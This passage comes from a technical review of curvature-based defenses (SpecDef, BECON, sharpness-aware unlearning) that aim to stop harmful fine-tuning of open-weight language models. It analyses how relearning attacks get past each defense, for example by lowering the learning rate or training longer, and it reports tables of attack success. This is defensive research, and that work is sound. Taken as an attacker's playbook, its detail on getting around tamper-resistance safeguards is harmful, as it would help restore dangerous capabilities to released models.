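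*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* studies how further training on pretraining data undoes an earlier fine-tuning. In experiments on Pythia-70M, curvature contributed more to each step's change in the fine-tuning loss when the earlier training had used a higher proportion of fine-tuning data. Curvature may therefore help explain why narrow safety training is easy to reverse, although Pythia-70M is a very small model.

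### Sharpness adjusts to the learning rate

On a quadratic loss, the sharpness limits the learning rate η, but in a neural network the learning rate also affects the sharpness. Cohen and colleagues found that when gradient descent uses all the training data at each step, the sharpness tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η and then fluctuates around that value. They call this the edge of stability. The loss no longer falls at every step, but it continues to fall over longer periods.

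One half of the tiny rectifier network from the discussion of rescaling shows how a network can escape high sharpness. Its loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². At w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.11, the sharpness is about 100, so the stability limit for the learning rate is about 0.02. With η = 0.03, the error would double at every step indefinitely under the quadratic approximation. The loss climbs at first, from 0.005 to about 466 after nine steps. But these steps also shrink w₁, which was causing the high sharpness, and gradient descent then settles at a minimum where the sharpness is only about 6. A language model might lose its abilities during such a jump in loss, so an attacker can't rely on this.

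In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained small image classifiers from the same starting weights with ten optimizers and a wide range of learning rates. At low learning rates, the choice of optimizer made almost no difference, and raising the rate lowered the final sharpness. At intermediate rates, the final sharpness rose with the learning rate. At high rates, it was inversely proportional to the learning rate, as expected at the edge of stability.

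For large language models, Kalra and colleagues use a measure called critical sharpness, which takes less computation than sharpness itself. They find the smallest learning rate at which the next update would increase the loss, which takes five or six evaluations of the loss, and divide 2 by it. On OLMo-2 7B, an open model with published checkpoints, critical sharpness dropped early in pretraining, then rose through the rest of pretraining and the next training stage while the learning rate fell. The sharpness of a released model therefore partly reflects the low learning rate at the end of its training, and it could fall again if an attacker trains the model at a higher learning rate.

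Whether this happens during an attack depends on the settings. Cai and colleagues found that language models often train at the edge of stability but leave it when the learning rate becomes small enough or the batch size falls below a threshold. Meterez and colleagues think the tests at small batch sizes were too short to detect instability, and found that training stays within a factor of two of a stability limit at every batch size they tried. At small batch sizes, that limit depends on gradient noise as well as sharpness. For Adam with the usual momentum of 0.9 and no weight decay, Kalra and colleagues' formula puts the limit on the preconditioned Hessian's sharpness at 38/η.

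Kalra and colleagues computed updates from training data that was mostly mathematics and measured how large a step each of several losses could tolerate. The pretraining loss was about ten times as sharp along these updates as the losses on other tasks. If the same holds for updates from harmful data, an attacker who wants to keep the model's general abilities might need a lower learning rate than the curvature of the harmful loss would allow.

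### Fast fine-tuning on an ill-conditioned loss

The measured Gauss-Newton spectrum suggests that the κ of an ordinary language model is at least a million. If so, gradient descent with the best constant learning rate would need over two million steps to cut the error in the flattest direction to 1% of its initial value. Yet Rosati and colleagues needed only 10 steps to make an undefended Llama-3.1-8B pass their test of harmful knowledge. Although they used a different model, loss and optimizer, the gap is so large that extreme ill-conditioning alone evidently doesn't make a model resistant.

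A common explanation is that the loss has a low effective rank, meaning that only a few directions have much curvature. Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to fine-tuning in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*. Instead of computing a gradient, their method, MeZO, moves all the weights slightly in a random direction and then in the opposite one, and uses the difference between the two losses to update the weights along that direction. Classical theory predicts that this is slower than gradient descent by a factor of about the number of parameters. But on a 13-billion-parameter model, MeZO took 20,000 steps, 32 times the 625 used for ordinary fine-tuning with Adam, and its best variant came within 1% of ordinary fine-tuning or did better on 7 of 11 tasks.

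Malladi and colleagues define the effective rank as

r = (sum of the eigenvalues) / λmax

Under their assumptions, the slowdown depends on r instead of the number of parameters. A model can have a low r and an enormous κ. If a model with 168 million parameters had eigenvalues exactly proportional to 1/i, κ would be 168 million but r would be only about 20. But r is sensitive to the exponent. With eigenvalues proportional to i^(−0.65), it would be about 2,200.

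A low r helps because a random step of length s increases a quadratic loss by an average of ½s² times the mean eigenvalue. When nearly all directions are flat, the mean is tiny, and the part of the step that doesn't improve the model does little harm. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) reports an extreme case with a related method that also fine-tunes through random changes to the weights. The weights move 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the direction that improves the model, and the model still improves.

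This explains why random steps work surprisingly well compared with gradient steps, but not why gradient steps are fast to begin with. Malladi and colleagues' bound on the total number of steps multiplies the effective rank by the rate for ordinary gradient descent, and that rate still contains a ratio much like κ. They also assumed that the effective rank is low, because measuring it would have taken too much computation. They based the assumption on earlier work with other networks and on evidence such as *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020), which found that training a small number of well-chosen coordinates can be as effective as training all the weights. Some later work, such as *Elucidating Subspace Perturbation in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025), treats the assumption as already validated.

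More recent evidence is also indirect. In *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with billions of parameters using only about 30 random variations per update. They infer that a small set of high-curvature directions accounts for most of the improvement. If that is also true of harmful fine-tuning, the low-curvature directions hardly matter to the attacker.

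Experiments on training from scratch suggest otherwise. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) reports that the gradient soon lies mostly along the few steepest eigenvectors, and suggests that learning may happen there too. Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD really happen in tiny subspaces?*, tested this by restricting each update to those directions, and the training loss stopped falling. When they removed those directions instead, training still worked. *BSFA* (2025) similarly finds that training speed depends markedly on the size of updates in the flat directions but hardly at all on their size in the steep ones, which is what a narrow valley would produce.

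Fine-tuning may differ because the model has already learned most of what it needs. Researchers could check this by measuring how the excess harmful loss is distributed across eigenvectors at release, as Meterez and colleagues did for the pretraining loss.

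## Raising the largest eigenvalue

A language model's κ depends on which tiny eigenvalues one ignores, but its sharpness, the largest eigenvalue, doesn't. An earlier workshop abstract by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, described the aim of their defense as controlling the Hessian's conditioning, to make training too slow and unstable to succeed on any task. The 2026 paper by Rosati and colleagues keeps the method, SpecDef, but bases its argument on sharpness alone.

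### Sharpness against κ

Multiplying the whole loss by a constant changes its sharpness but not κ, and the attacker can cancel the change by adjusting the learning rate. With Adam, the attacker doesn't even need to make that adjustment. Sharpness alone therefore doesn't determine how fast a model trains.

Raising only the largest eigenvalues increases the condition number κ, and it slows gradient descent along the flatter directions if the learning rate η is lowered to match. For the loss ½(100x² + y²), raising the curvature along x from 100 to 10,000 increases both sharpness and κ a hundredfold. With η = 1/λmax, the error in y then takes about 46,000 steps to fall to 1% of its initial value, instead of 458. *DRIVE* (2026), a method for weighting fine-tuning data, tries to speed up training by enlarging the small eigenvalues, which lowers κ.

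Rosati and colleagues report that, in practice, many language models fail to learn at learning rates below about 10⁻⁶, so a defender who forces the attacker below that rate should stop the attack. But this threshold comes from training ordinary models for about 500 steps. A model whose outputs are much more sensitive to changes in its weights might still learn at a far lower rate.

### From a weight matrix to the Hessian

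A developer can't edit a language model's Hessian directly but can edit the model's weight matrices. Rosati and colleagues prove that a large singular value in a weight matrix can force a large singular value in the Hessian.

The simplest case is a three-layer network with one weight per layer and no activation functions, f = w₃w₂w₁x. Differentiating f with respect to w₁ and then w₃ gives w₂x, so the middle weight determines how strongly the outer two interact. If w₂ = 1,000 and x = 1, the Hessian block for w₁ and w₃ has rows (0, 1,000) and (1,000, 0), and its eigenvalues are 1,000 and −1,000.

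With weight matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃ and activation functions between them, the same block of the Hessian is a product AW₂ᵀC. The factor A contains the input and the slopes of the first activation functions, and C contains the slopes of the second. No block of a matrix can have a larger singular value than the whole matrix, so a lower bound for the block is also one for the Hessian. For any block of the form ABC in which B is a weight matrix, the theorem gives

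σ_max(H) ≥ σ_r(A) · σ_max(B) · σ_s(C) · cos ψ₁ · cos ψ₂

where σ_r(A) is the r-th largest singular value of A, and one can choose r and s to make the right side as large as possible.

The two cosines measure alignment, or how well the directions that one factor stretches match the directions that the next factor passes on. If B = diag(1,000, 1) and A = diag(0, 1), then AB = diag(0, 1). A discards the direction in which B stretches, so the large stretch disappears and the bound is rightly zero. But the bound can also be zero when the product is still large. Rosati and colleagues rotated one 2 × 2 matrix relative to another and found that the bound fell from 2.79 to 0 at 90 degrees, while the largest singular value of the product fell only to 2.53.

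The lower bound held in every test on networks four units wide. When the largest singular value of a ReLU network's middle weight matrix rose from 10 to 1,000, the average bound rose from about 3.4 to 309, and the Hessian's largest singular value rose from 7.8 to 580.

These figures describe the Hessian of the network's output, whose contribution to the loss Hessian shrinks with the model's errors. Rosati and colleagues therefore expect their bound to weaken as training reduces those errors. The bound does not apply to ordinary linear regression, whose Hessian XᵀX contains no weights. It also constrains only an eigenvalue's size, not its sign, so the sharpest direction could curve downward, as one direction does in the three-weight example.

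To connect sharpness with training speed, they trained three kinds of small network and found that the number of training steps rose with the weights' largest singular value. However, they set each learning rate to 0.1 divided by the sharpness, so the slowdown they measured was partly a result of that choice.

### Sharper weights, same outputs

SpecDef takes the singular value decomposition of a weight matrix, UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values and U and V hold the matching directions. It multiplies the k largest singular values by a number α, then inserts a new linear layer that divides by α along the same directions. With k = 1 and α = 1,000, the matrix diag(3, 1) becomes diag(3,000, 1), followed by a layer diag(0.001, 1). Their product is still diag(3, 1), so the model computes the same function as before.

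The procedure involves no training and takes under 15 seconds for ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller of OpenAI's open-weight models. Even at α = 1 billion, scores on four general benchmarks moved by at most one percentage point. The inserted layers add parameters, and deforming every layer can double the model's size.

The proof that SpecDef raises sharpness has a gap. It relies on the Hessian block for W₁ and W₃, which contains the product of the deformed matrix and the inserted one. This product equals the original W₂, so the block does not change, however large α is. The conclusion still holds, because the block for W₁ and the inserted layer contains the deformed matrix without the inserted matrix that compensates for it. Rosati and colleagues measured this second block in their numerical test.

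The loss ½(p − 1.01)² + ½(q − 1.01)², with weights p and q both starting at 1, shows how SpecDef slows an attack. Gradient descent with η = 1 finishes in one step. Replacing p with a product cw, where w = 1,000 and c = 0.001, gives the same initial loss but a curvature of a million along c, so the learning rate must stay below about 0.000002. At η = 0.000001, the error in q takes about 4.6 million steps to fall to 1% of its initial value. The error in p still disappears in one step, because any change in c changes p by a thousand times as much.

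The slowdown therefore applies only to what the attacker must learn through the other weights. In a deformed language model, the steep directions might be enough for an attack. Changes to an inserted layer can quickly alter how the model responds along the k amplified directions. This resembles LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a low-rank change to a weight matrix and often needs only a few directions.

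The effect is easier to see with Adam, whose early steps move each weight by roughly η regardless of the gradient's size. At η = 10⁻⁶, p would originally need about 10,000 steps to reach its target of 1.01, but after the split c needs only about 10. At 30 times that learning rate, the first step after the split moves p from 1 to about 1.03, well past the target. The same change can therefore speed up an attack at one learning rate and destabilize it at another.

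### Steps that suffice

Rosati and colleagues support their argument with two classical results about the number of steps, k. One says that gradient descent brings the gradient down to size ε when

k ≥ (L‖θ₀ − θ*‖)² / ε²

and the other that Nesterov's method, a form of momentum, brings the excess loss of a convex function down to ε when

k ≥ √(2L‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε) − 1

Here θ₀ is the starting point, θ* is a stationary point, and L is the largest curvature anywhere, so it is at least as large as the sharpness at release. The paper calls both formulas lower bounds on the number of steps.

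The paper's appendix instead proves upper bounds on the number of steps needed. Each proof takes a guarantee about the result after k steps and solves for a k that makes the guarantee strong enough. That many steps are enough, but fewer may be too. For example, on ½(100x² + y²), starting from (1, 0), the first formula gives 10,000 steps for ε = 1, while gradient descent with η = 0.01 needs only one.

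Raising L weakens the guarantee of fast training without proving that training will be slow. SpecDef can also shorten the distance ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ in Nesterov's formula. In the two-weight example, if p is the only weight that has to change, splitting it multiplies the curvature by a million and divides the required distance by a thousand, so the product L‖θ₀ − θ*‖² stays about the same. Experiments are needed to determine whether SpecDef protects a real model.

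### Earlier defenses across learning rates

The main experiment is a relearning attack on the eight-billion-parameter Llama. The attacker trains the model on 1,020 multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and 255 other questions serve as the test. Each run lasts at most 510 steps. Rosati and colleagues check the model every ten steps and stop the run if its score has passed 60% or it has diverged, meaning that its perplexity on ordinary text has doubled. SpecDef multiplies the top 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers.

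The table gives the average number of steps over three runs and, in brackets, the final score. ELM, RMU and GradDiff are unlearning methods. SpecDef starts from the ELM model.

| Model | η = 10⁻⁶ | η = 10⁻⁵ | η = 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 93 (61%) | 20 (63%) | 10 (61%) |
| ELM | 120 (61%) | 23 (62%) | 20 (67%) |
| RMU | 510 (56%) | 30 (63%) | 23 (65%) |
| GradDiff | 510 (44%) | 70 (62%) | 50 (62%) |
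| TAR | 510 (31%) | 66 (64%) | 66 (62%) |
| Separate model pretrained on filtered data | not tested | 510 (48%) | 126 (62%) |
| SpecDef, α = 10,000 | 10 (20%), diverged | 10 (19%), diverged | 10 (20%), diverged |

Most of the earlier defenses appear to work at the lowest learning rate, but none works at the highest, where fine-tuning overcomes the longest-lasting one in 126 steps. These results support the earlier warning in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* against relying too heavily on such methods.

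The step counts in the SpecDef row are low because every run had diverged by the first check. The scores are below the 25% expected from guessing. Rosati and colleagues reasonably count such a collapse as a successful defense, but it is not evidence of slow learning.

The model does seem to have learned slowly in one run. At α = 1,000 and the lowest learning rate, the three runs averaged 176 steps, with a standard deviation of 288. Those figures fit two runs that diverged by the first check and one that trained for all 510 steps without reaching 60%. The unmodified ELM model needed 120 steps at the same rate, so the attack in that run lasted more than four times as long.

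### When a multiplier helps the attacker

Rosati and colleagues also trained models on harmful questions paired with harmful answers. They stopped each run when a classifier judged more than 60% of the model's responses harmful or when perplexity doubled. For GPT-OSS-20B, they used LoRA. This table gives results at the lowest learning rate they tested for each model, again with the final score in brackets:

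| Model | No multiplier | α = 1,000 | α = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 293 (62%) | 33 (67%), some runs diverged | 13 (62%), some runs diverged |
| Llama with RepNoise | 2,597 (10%) | 40 (71%), no runs diverged | 16 (58%), all runs diverged |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 580 (61%) | 16 (67%), some runs diverged | 10 (26%), all runs diverged |

Adding SpecDef at α = 1,000 to RepNoise, an earlier defense, made the model much easier to attack. RepNoise alone had held harmfulness to 10% for 2,597 steps. With SpecDef added, all three attacks succeeded, in 40 steps on average, and none of the models broke.

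The other rows are harder to interpret because the classifier can mistake garbled text for harmful text. But a run that stopped early without diverging must have reached the harmfulness target. On GPT-OSS-20B, at least one attack therefore succeeded within about 20 steps, compared with 580 steps for the model as released.

Rosati and colleagues acknowledge the acceleration, attribute it to larger gradients at step sizes that remain stable, and say that small multipliers are not meant to provide protection. But what counts as small depends on the model and the attack. A multiplier of 10,000 broke every Llama relearning run, but some runs still reached the target when the attack used harmful answers at the lowest rate. Those runs all diverged only when the multiplier was a million, with harmfulness near 4%. Sharpness increased in all these cases, but the attack became easier in some and impossible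 in others.

### Lower learning rates

An attacker whose training diverges will normally try a lower learning rate. The Llama experiments stop at 10⁻⁶, roughly the lowest rate that works on an undefended model, so they don't show whether a deformed model would learn at 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁹, where training could still make progress along the amplified directions.

Experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator, go lower. Rosati and colleagues started with a version that could no longer imitate Van Gogh's style and tried to restore the style with 50 passes of LoRA training on 20 images. They compared the output with reference images, using the undefended model after its own attack as the baseline. A gap of zero means that the attacker recovered the style as fully as without SpecDef. With all 48 cross-attention matrices deformed, one of their three measures gave these gaps:

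| Learning rate | α = 10,000 | α = 100,000 | α = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 44% | 44% | 77% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 33% | 40% | 77% |
| 10⁻⁶ | −8% | 34% | 50% |
| 10⁻⁷ | −9% | −2% | 39% |

The protection vanishes at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ when α = 10,000 and at 10⁻⁷ when α = 100,000. The attacker seems able to offset a tenfold larger multiplier with a learning rate about ten times smaller, as in the two-weight example, and without training for longer. At α = 1 million, the lowest rate tested still left a gap of 39%, and the effect of a lower rate is unknown.

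A related test measured whether an attack could restore a model's ability to generate nude images. After the attack, the undefended model produced 311 detections of nudity, and a model protected by IMMA produced about 128. SpecDef with α = 10,000 reduced the count to zero when applied to at least 25 cross-attention matrices. Applying it to five matrices resulted in 271 detections, and applying it to one with α = 1,000 resulted in 408, more than with no defense.

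Rosati and colleagues found stronger evidence for SpecDef in a toy problem. They trained a network with hidden layers eight units wide to separate two interlocking spirals, and retuned each optimizer after the deformation. Adam's best learning rate fell from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁷, and its accuracy after 1,000 passes through the data fell from 81% to 65%. The accuracy of K-FAC, which approximates curvature within each layer, fell from 84% to 62%. Lowering the learning rate therefore does not always let an attacker recover the lost accuracy. Newton's method performed poorly even on the original network, and its accuracy stayed at about 62%.

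On Llama, they tried three optimizers that correct for curvature or for the shape of each update. Muon, which evens out the singular values of each matrix update, was the most successful. At its highest learning rate, it needed 316 steps on the ELM model and an average of 140 after SpecDef with α = 1,000, with no divergence. At α = 10,000, every run at that rate diverged. According to *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026), the preconditioned Hessian, not the raw sharpness, governs Muon's behavior, as it does Adam's.

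Training can also lower sharpness. In *A new algorithmic approach for finding flat minima* (2026), a step-size rule designed for this purpose cut the largest eigenvalue from 1,475 to 27 in 400 steps of fine-tuning a language model, with slightly worse validation loss. That model had no defense, and the rule might fail on a model with SpecDef's extreme curvature.

### Slowing everyone

SpecDef does not use harmful data. It changes the weights the same way regardless of what the next user wants to teach the model, so a hospital fine-tuning the model on medical notes faces the same instability as an attacker. Rosati and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest tying particular singular values to particular data, which would make the method more like selective immunization.

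Rosati and colleagues also distinguish safety from security. Safety concerns people who might weaken a model's safeguards by accident, and an obstacle to all fine-tuning can be useful in that case. Security concerns attackers with varying skill and resources who try to get past the defense. The researchers prove that an informed attacker can restore fast convergence using resources that grow linearly with the size of the model. They conclude that controlling the convergence rate may deter people with little skill or compute but cannot provide a security guarantee.

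### Curvature and knowledge

A model gives essentially the same answers before and after SpecDef. The method may make the model's sharpness thousands of times higher, but it doesn't remove any knowledge. If the original can produce instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, so can the deformed version, without any fine-tuning. This is why Rosati and colleagues had to apply SpecDef to a model that ELM had already changed.

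The earlier defenses lowered the model's score on the dangerous questions, yet the singular values of the defended models' weight matrices closely match those of the original Llama. Since these values can also change enormously without changing behavior, neither they nor the sharpness they control can measure how much dangerous knowledge remains in a model.

*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) tested whether ordinary training can create sharpness, which might then be more closely tied to what the model has learned. The experiment rewarded a high Hessian trace (the sum of the eigenvalues) while penalizing changes in the outputs. It applied the reward to all the parameters, to the first layer alone, or to a random 10% or 50% of the parameters. In every case, the outputs drifted before the trace came near the level that rescaling two adjacent matrices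 reaches without changing the outputs.

The largest eigenvalue alone cannot predict even the speed of fine-tuning, because it measures curvature in only one direction. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* points out that limiting the largest eigenvalue does not necessarily lower the curvature in the direction that fine-tuning takes. Similarly, raising it may not obstruct movement in that direction.

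## Small gradients and flat regions

Raising the largest eigenvalue makes the harmful loss steeper in some direction, but the attacker may not need to move in that direction. Another approach flattens the harmful loss around the released weights, so that each training step gains little. Nguyen and colleagues want to combine the two approaches. They call the flat region, where the harmful loss is still high but its gradient is small, a plateau, and argue that without one, a large κ does not reliably slow an attacker.

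### What a small gradient implies

Their argument starts from two inequalities. Suppose that every eigenvalue of the Hessian lies between two positive numbers, λmin and λmax, at every setting of the weights. If E is the excess loss L(θ) − L*, then

2λmin E ≤ ‖∇L(θ)‖² ≤ 2λmax E

The left half holds because a loss with curvature of at least λmin everywhere cannot fall more than ‖∇L‖²/(2λmin) below its current value. The right half holds because one gradient step with η = 1/λmax lowers the loss by at least ‖∇L‖²/(2λmax), and the loss cannot go below L*.

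Rearranging the left half gives λmin ≤ ‖∇L‖²/(2E). So if the gradient is small and the excess loss is large, the smallest eigenvalue must be small. For example, if the gradient norm is 0.01 and the excess loss is 2, λmin is at most 0.000025.

A large κ does not force the gradient to be small. For the loss function ½(100x² + y²), which has κ = 100, the gradient norm at a loss of 50.5 can be anywhere from about 10 to about 100. It is about 100 at (1, 1) and about 14 at (0.1, 10). The largest norm in this range is √κ times the smallest, but κ does not determine where in the range a released model lies.

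A small gradient doesn't imply a large κ either. The one-parameter loss ½ × 0.000025x² has an excess loss of 2 and a gradient of 0.01 at x = 400, but its κ is 1. With η = 40,000, gradient descent would reach the minimum in one step. A small gradient slows gradient descent only if the attacker can't take larger steps to compensate, and in this theory λmax limits the step size.

A small harmful gradient does not necessarily mean the model has nearly learned the harmful task. Nguyen and colleagues argue that only the left inequality could imply this, and it becomes weaker as λmin falls. Their immunized model also refuses normally. Before any attack, a classifier flagged 0.67% of its answers to malicious questions as harmful, compared with 0.81% after ordinary safety training.

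### A lower bound on the attacker's steps

Nguyen and colleagues then bound the excess loss from above and below. The lower bound is the one a defender needs. For κ > 2 and a learning rate between 1/(κλmax) and 2/λmax, it is

E_{t+1} ≥ (1 − 1/κ)^{3(t+1)} E_0 − (η − 1/(κλmax))(1 − 1/κ²) Σ_i (1 − 1/κ)^{3(t−i)} ‖∇L(θ_i)‖²

A larger κ keeps the first term close to the starting loss, and smaller gradients reduce the amount subtracted. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a defender needs both a large κ and small gradients.

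The theorem as printed is false because its sum starts at i = 1, which omits the gradient at the released weights. In the valley with κ = 100, gradient descent from (1, 0) with η = 0.01 reaches the minimum in one step, but under the printed bound at least 48.5 of the original 50 units of loss must remain. The single-step inequality in the proof is correct, and applying it from the first step restores the missing term. The lower bound on the remaining loss then becomes −50.5, which is true but uninformative because the loss in this valley is never negative.

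κ also plays a smaller part than the formula suggests. On a convex loss, one step of gradient descent lowers the loss by at most η‖∇L‖². Adding up the steps gives a lower bound without any condition number:

E_t ≥ E_0 − η(‖∇L(θ_0)‖² + … + ‖∇L(θ_{t−1})‖²)

The proof by Nguyen and colleagues begins with a slightly sharper version of the one-step inequality. κ enters when they replace part of the gradient term with the largest value that λmax and E allow. This replacement weakens the inequality, though less when κ is large. The theorem therefore supports the claim that small gradients slow an attacker, but it does not show that a larger κ slows the attacker further.

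Sharpness does help in the convex case, because it limits η. With a stable learning rate, the gradient norm never grows from one step to the next, so removing a fraction f of the excess loss takes at least

f E_0 / (η‖∇L(θ_0)‖²)

steps, which is more than ½ f λmax E_0 / ‖∇L(θ_0)‖². From (0.1, 10) with η = 0.01, the first expression shows that removing 99% of the loss takes at least 25 steps (the actual number is 229). From (1, 1), it cannot rule out success in one step.

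The ratio λmax E / ‖∇L‖² combines the quantities the two approaches are meant to control. Multiplying the loss by a constant doesn't change it, and it can't exceed κ/2. A large ratio therefore requires a large κ, but the ratio can be small even when κ is large. At (1, 1), for example, κ is 100 and the ratio is about 0.5.

All of this requires the loss to have positive curvature everywhere, which is not true of language models. The loss cos x, for example, has a plateau around its maximum at x = 0. At x = 0.001 the gradient is only about 0.001 in size and the excess loss is almost 2, but the curvature is about −1, so λmin, defined as the smallest singular value, is about 1 and not small. With η = 0.5, each step multiplies x by about 1.5, and gradient descent passes x = 1 after 18 steps. Starting a thousand times closer to the maximum would add only about 17 steps. On a convex loss, making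 the gradient a thousand times smaller at the same excess loss and learning rate would raise the minimum number of steps a millionfold.

### BECON

The method that Nguyen and colleagues build on this theory, BECON, adds three terms to ordinary safety training. The plateau term takes a short trial step of length ρ down the harmful gradient and penalizes the resulting fall in the harmful loss L_H:

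L_H(θ) − L_H(θ − ρ∇L_H/‖∇L_H‖) ≈ ρ‖∇L_H‖

The penalty gives extra weight to the harmful examples whose loss changes most in the trial step.

The other two terms are meant to raise κ. BECON splits a batch of 16 harmful examples into four groups of four and computes the average gradient of each group, g_1 to g_4. It then changes the weights to shrink the smallest of the four squared norms ‖g_k‖² and enlarge the largest. The derivative of ‖g_k‖² is 2Hg_k, where H is the Hessian of that group's loss, and BECON approximates this derivative using the difference between two gradients.

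Immunizing Llama-2-7B this way took 5.7 hours, about twice as long as TAR, but used less GPU memory. Nguyen and colleagues merge the trained adapter into the model's weights before release, so an attacker cannot simply discard it.

### How much curvature four gradients measure

The case for using gradient norms rests on an identity for the Gauss-Newton matrix. If the target answers are samples from the model's own predictions, the expected gradient is zero and the covariance of the gradients equals the Gauss-Newton matrix. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, with such samples, a multiple of

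g_1g_1ᵀ + g_2g_2ᵀ + g_3g_3ᵀ + g_4g_4ᵀ

is an unbiased estimate of the Gauss-Newton matrix for the batch. Up to the same constant, the largest eigenvalue of this sum is at least the largest ‖g_k‖², and its smallest non-zero eigenvalue is at most the smallest ‖g_k‖².

However, the sum has at most four non-zero eigenvalues. An unbiased estimate of a matrix does not give an unbiased estimate of its eigenvalues, and we can infer almost nothing about the flattest of millions or billions of directions from the smallest of four eigenvalues. The norms also don't depend on the angles between the gradients. If two groups have gradients (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), their squared norms are almost equal, but the κ of the corresponding sum is about 40,000.

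BECON also departs from the identity in practice, because it uses the harmful answers in the dataset instead of samples from the model. When the model refuses, this makes the squared gradient very different from the curvature. If the model chooses between two tokens and gives the harmful one probability p, the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the difference between the tokens' scores is (1 − p)², and the curvature is p(1 − p). These are equal at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.001 the squared gradient is 999 times the curvature.

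So on a refusing model, ‖g_k‖² mostly measures how strongly a group of harmful examples would change the weights. Shrinking the smallest norm acts as a second gradient penalty on the group with the weakest effect, while enlarging the largest norm works against the plateau term.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the harmful answers give a biased estimate, and they also tested BECON with sampled answers. The two versions' harmful scores differed by at most 1.7 percentage points, so the choice of answers matters little. However, this comparison doesn't show that either version changes the curvature an attacker meets.

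The only direct measurement of the spectrum is for one adapter matrix in the last block of Qwen3-0.6B. Its largest singular value rose and its smallest fell during immunization. This is the intended direction, but it is a single matrix in a model less than a tenth the size of those in the main experiments.

### Which term does the work

The main experiments imitate a company that fine-tunes its model on data from customers. The customer's 1,000 examples belong to a harmless task, except that 200 of them are harmful. The harmful score is the percentage of 699 malicious questions that the fine-tuned model answers in a way the classifier flags. For Llama-2-7B, the scores were:

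| Harmless task | No immunization | κ terms only | Plateau term only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 23.94 | 20.13 | 10.40 | 3.72 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 36.29 | 12.49 | 13.07 | 11.16 |
| Topics of news articles | 34.57 | 13.59 | 15.93 | 13.59 |

Nguyen and colleagues use the mathematics row as their ablation. It suggests that the plateau term provides most of the benefit and that the κ terms add usefully to it. In the other rows, however, the κ terms alone do slightly better than the plateau term alone, and combining them helps little or not at all. On Qwen3-4B with the mathematics task, the κ terms alone even beat the full method, with a score of 3.05 against 4.77.

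The κ terms are clearly effective in this setting, but they may not work by changing κ, since one of them lowers harmful gradients directly. The experiments always use both terms together. Testing them separately would show how much of the effect comes from shrinking the smallest gradient and how much from enlarging the largest.

A comparison with Zheng and colleagues' method supports the gradient explanation. Nguyen and colleagues adapted that method to Llama-2-7B, computing κ from the model's features. The harmful scores on the three tasks were 27.75, 38.57 and 38.01, each a few points worse than with no immunization. Raising a feature-based κ gave no protection here, though a competing team's adaptation may not show the method at its best.

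Methods based on flatness alone score about the same as the plateau term on the mathematics task. Booster, an earlier defense that also penalizes the fall in harmful loss after a small step, scored 9.06. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) limits the influence of harmful gradients both before and during fine-tuning, and the part that acts before fine-tuning scored 10.87. The score drops to 3.72 when BECON adds the κ terms, which is the best evidence that those terms contribute something beyond flatness.

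### A longer attack

Someone who downloads the weights can train on harmful data alone, for as long as they like. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with adapters and AdamW, a common variant of Adam. The table gives the harmful score after increasing numbers of passes through the data:

| Defense | 5 passes | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.63 | 50.64 | 54.51 | 55.08 | 54.94 |
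| RepNoise | 13.02 | 16.31 | 15.74 | 43.35 | 55.79 |
| Booster | 1.43 | 2.58 | 24.32 | 48.78 | 51.93 |
| BECON | 1.00 | 3.43 | 27.47 | 50.21 | 52.50 |

BECON keeps the score near zero for ten passes, but then its protection fails. After 100 passes, the scores for all four defenses are within four points of each other. Nguyen and colleagues say BECON slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it. The curve has the shape expected from a plateau, with little progress at first and a quick rise once training leaves the flat region. The size of the delay is hard to judge because the test includes no undefended model.

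Most of these results come from a single random seed, and RepNoise's scores vary widely between seeds. At 20 passes, RepNoise scored 15.74 with the first seed and 44.35 and 36.91 with two others, while BECON stayed between 24 and 28.

Booster has no curvature term, yet its score is lower than BECON's in four of the five columns, by up to three points. The advantage of the κ terms in the customer-data experiments disappears when the attacker trains only on harmful data, which is the setting that matters for open weights. If a larger κ were slowing the attack, we would expect the advantage to grow in this setting, because a narrow valley has more effect over a long attack.

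BECON also makes the model less useful to ordinary users in some ways. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 76.30% to 71.74%, and accuracy after fine-tuning on mathematics fell from 18.17% to 15.97%. But the result of fine-tuning on the news task rose from 84.10% to 88.47%.

### Flattening the forgetting loss

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) apply flatness to unlearning in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*. They lower the curvature of the loss used to remove knowledge, and find that attackers then recover less of that knowledge.

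They start with negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method that makes the model less likely to produce the text it should forget. The forgetting loss, ℓ_f, is low when the model has forgotten. Fan and colleagues treat the relearning attacker as an adversary who may move the weights by a distance of up to ρ, and train the model to keep ℓ_f low even after the worst such move. This is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), originally a technique for improving generalization. The worst move is approximately a step of length ρ up the gradient of ℓ_f, so to first order SAM minimizes

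ℓ_f(θ) + ρ‖∇ℓ_f(θ)‖

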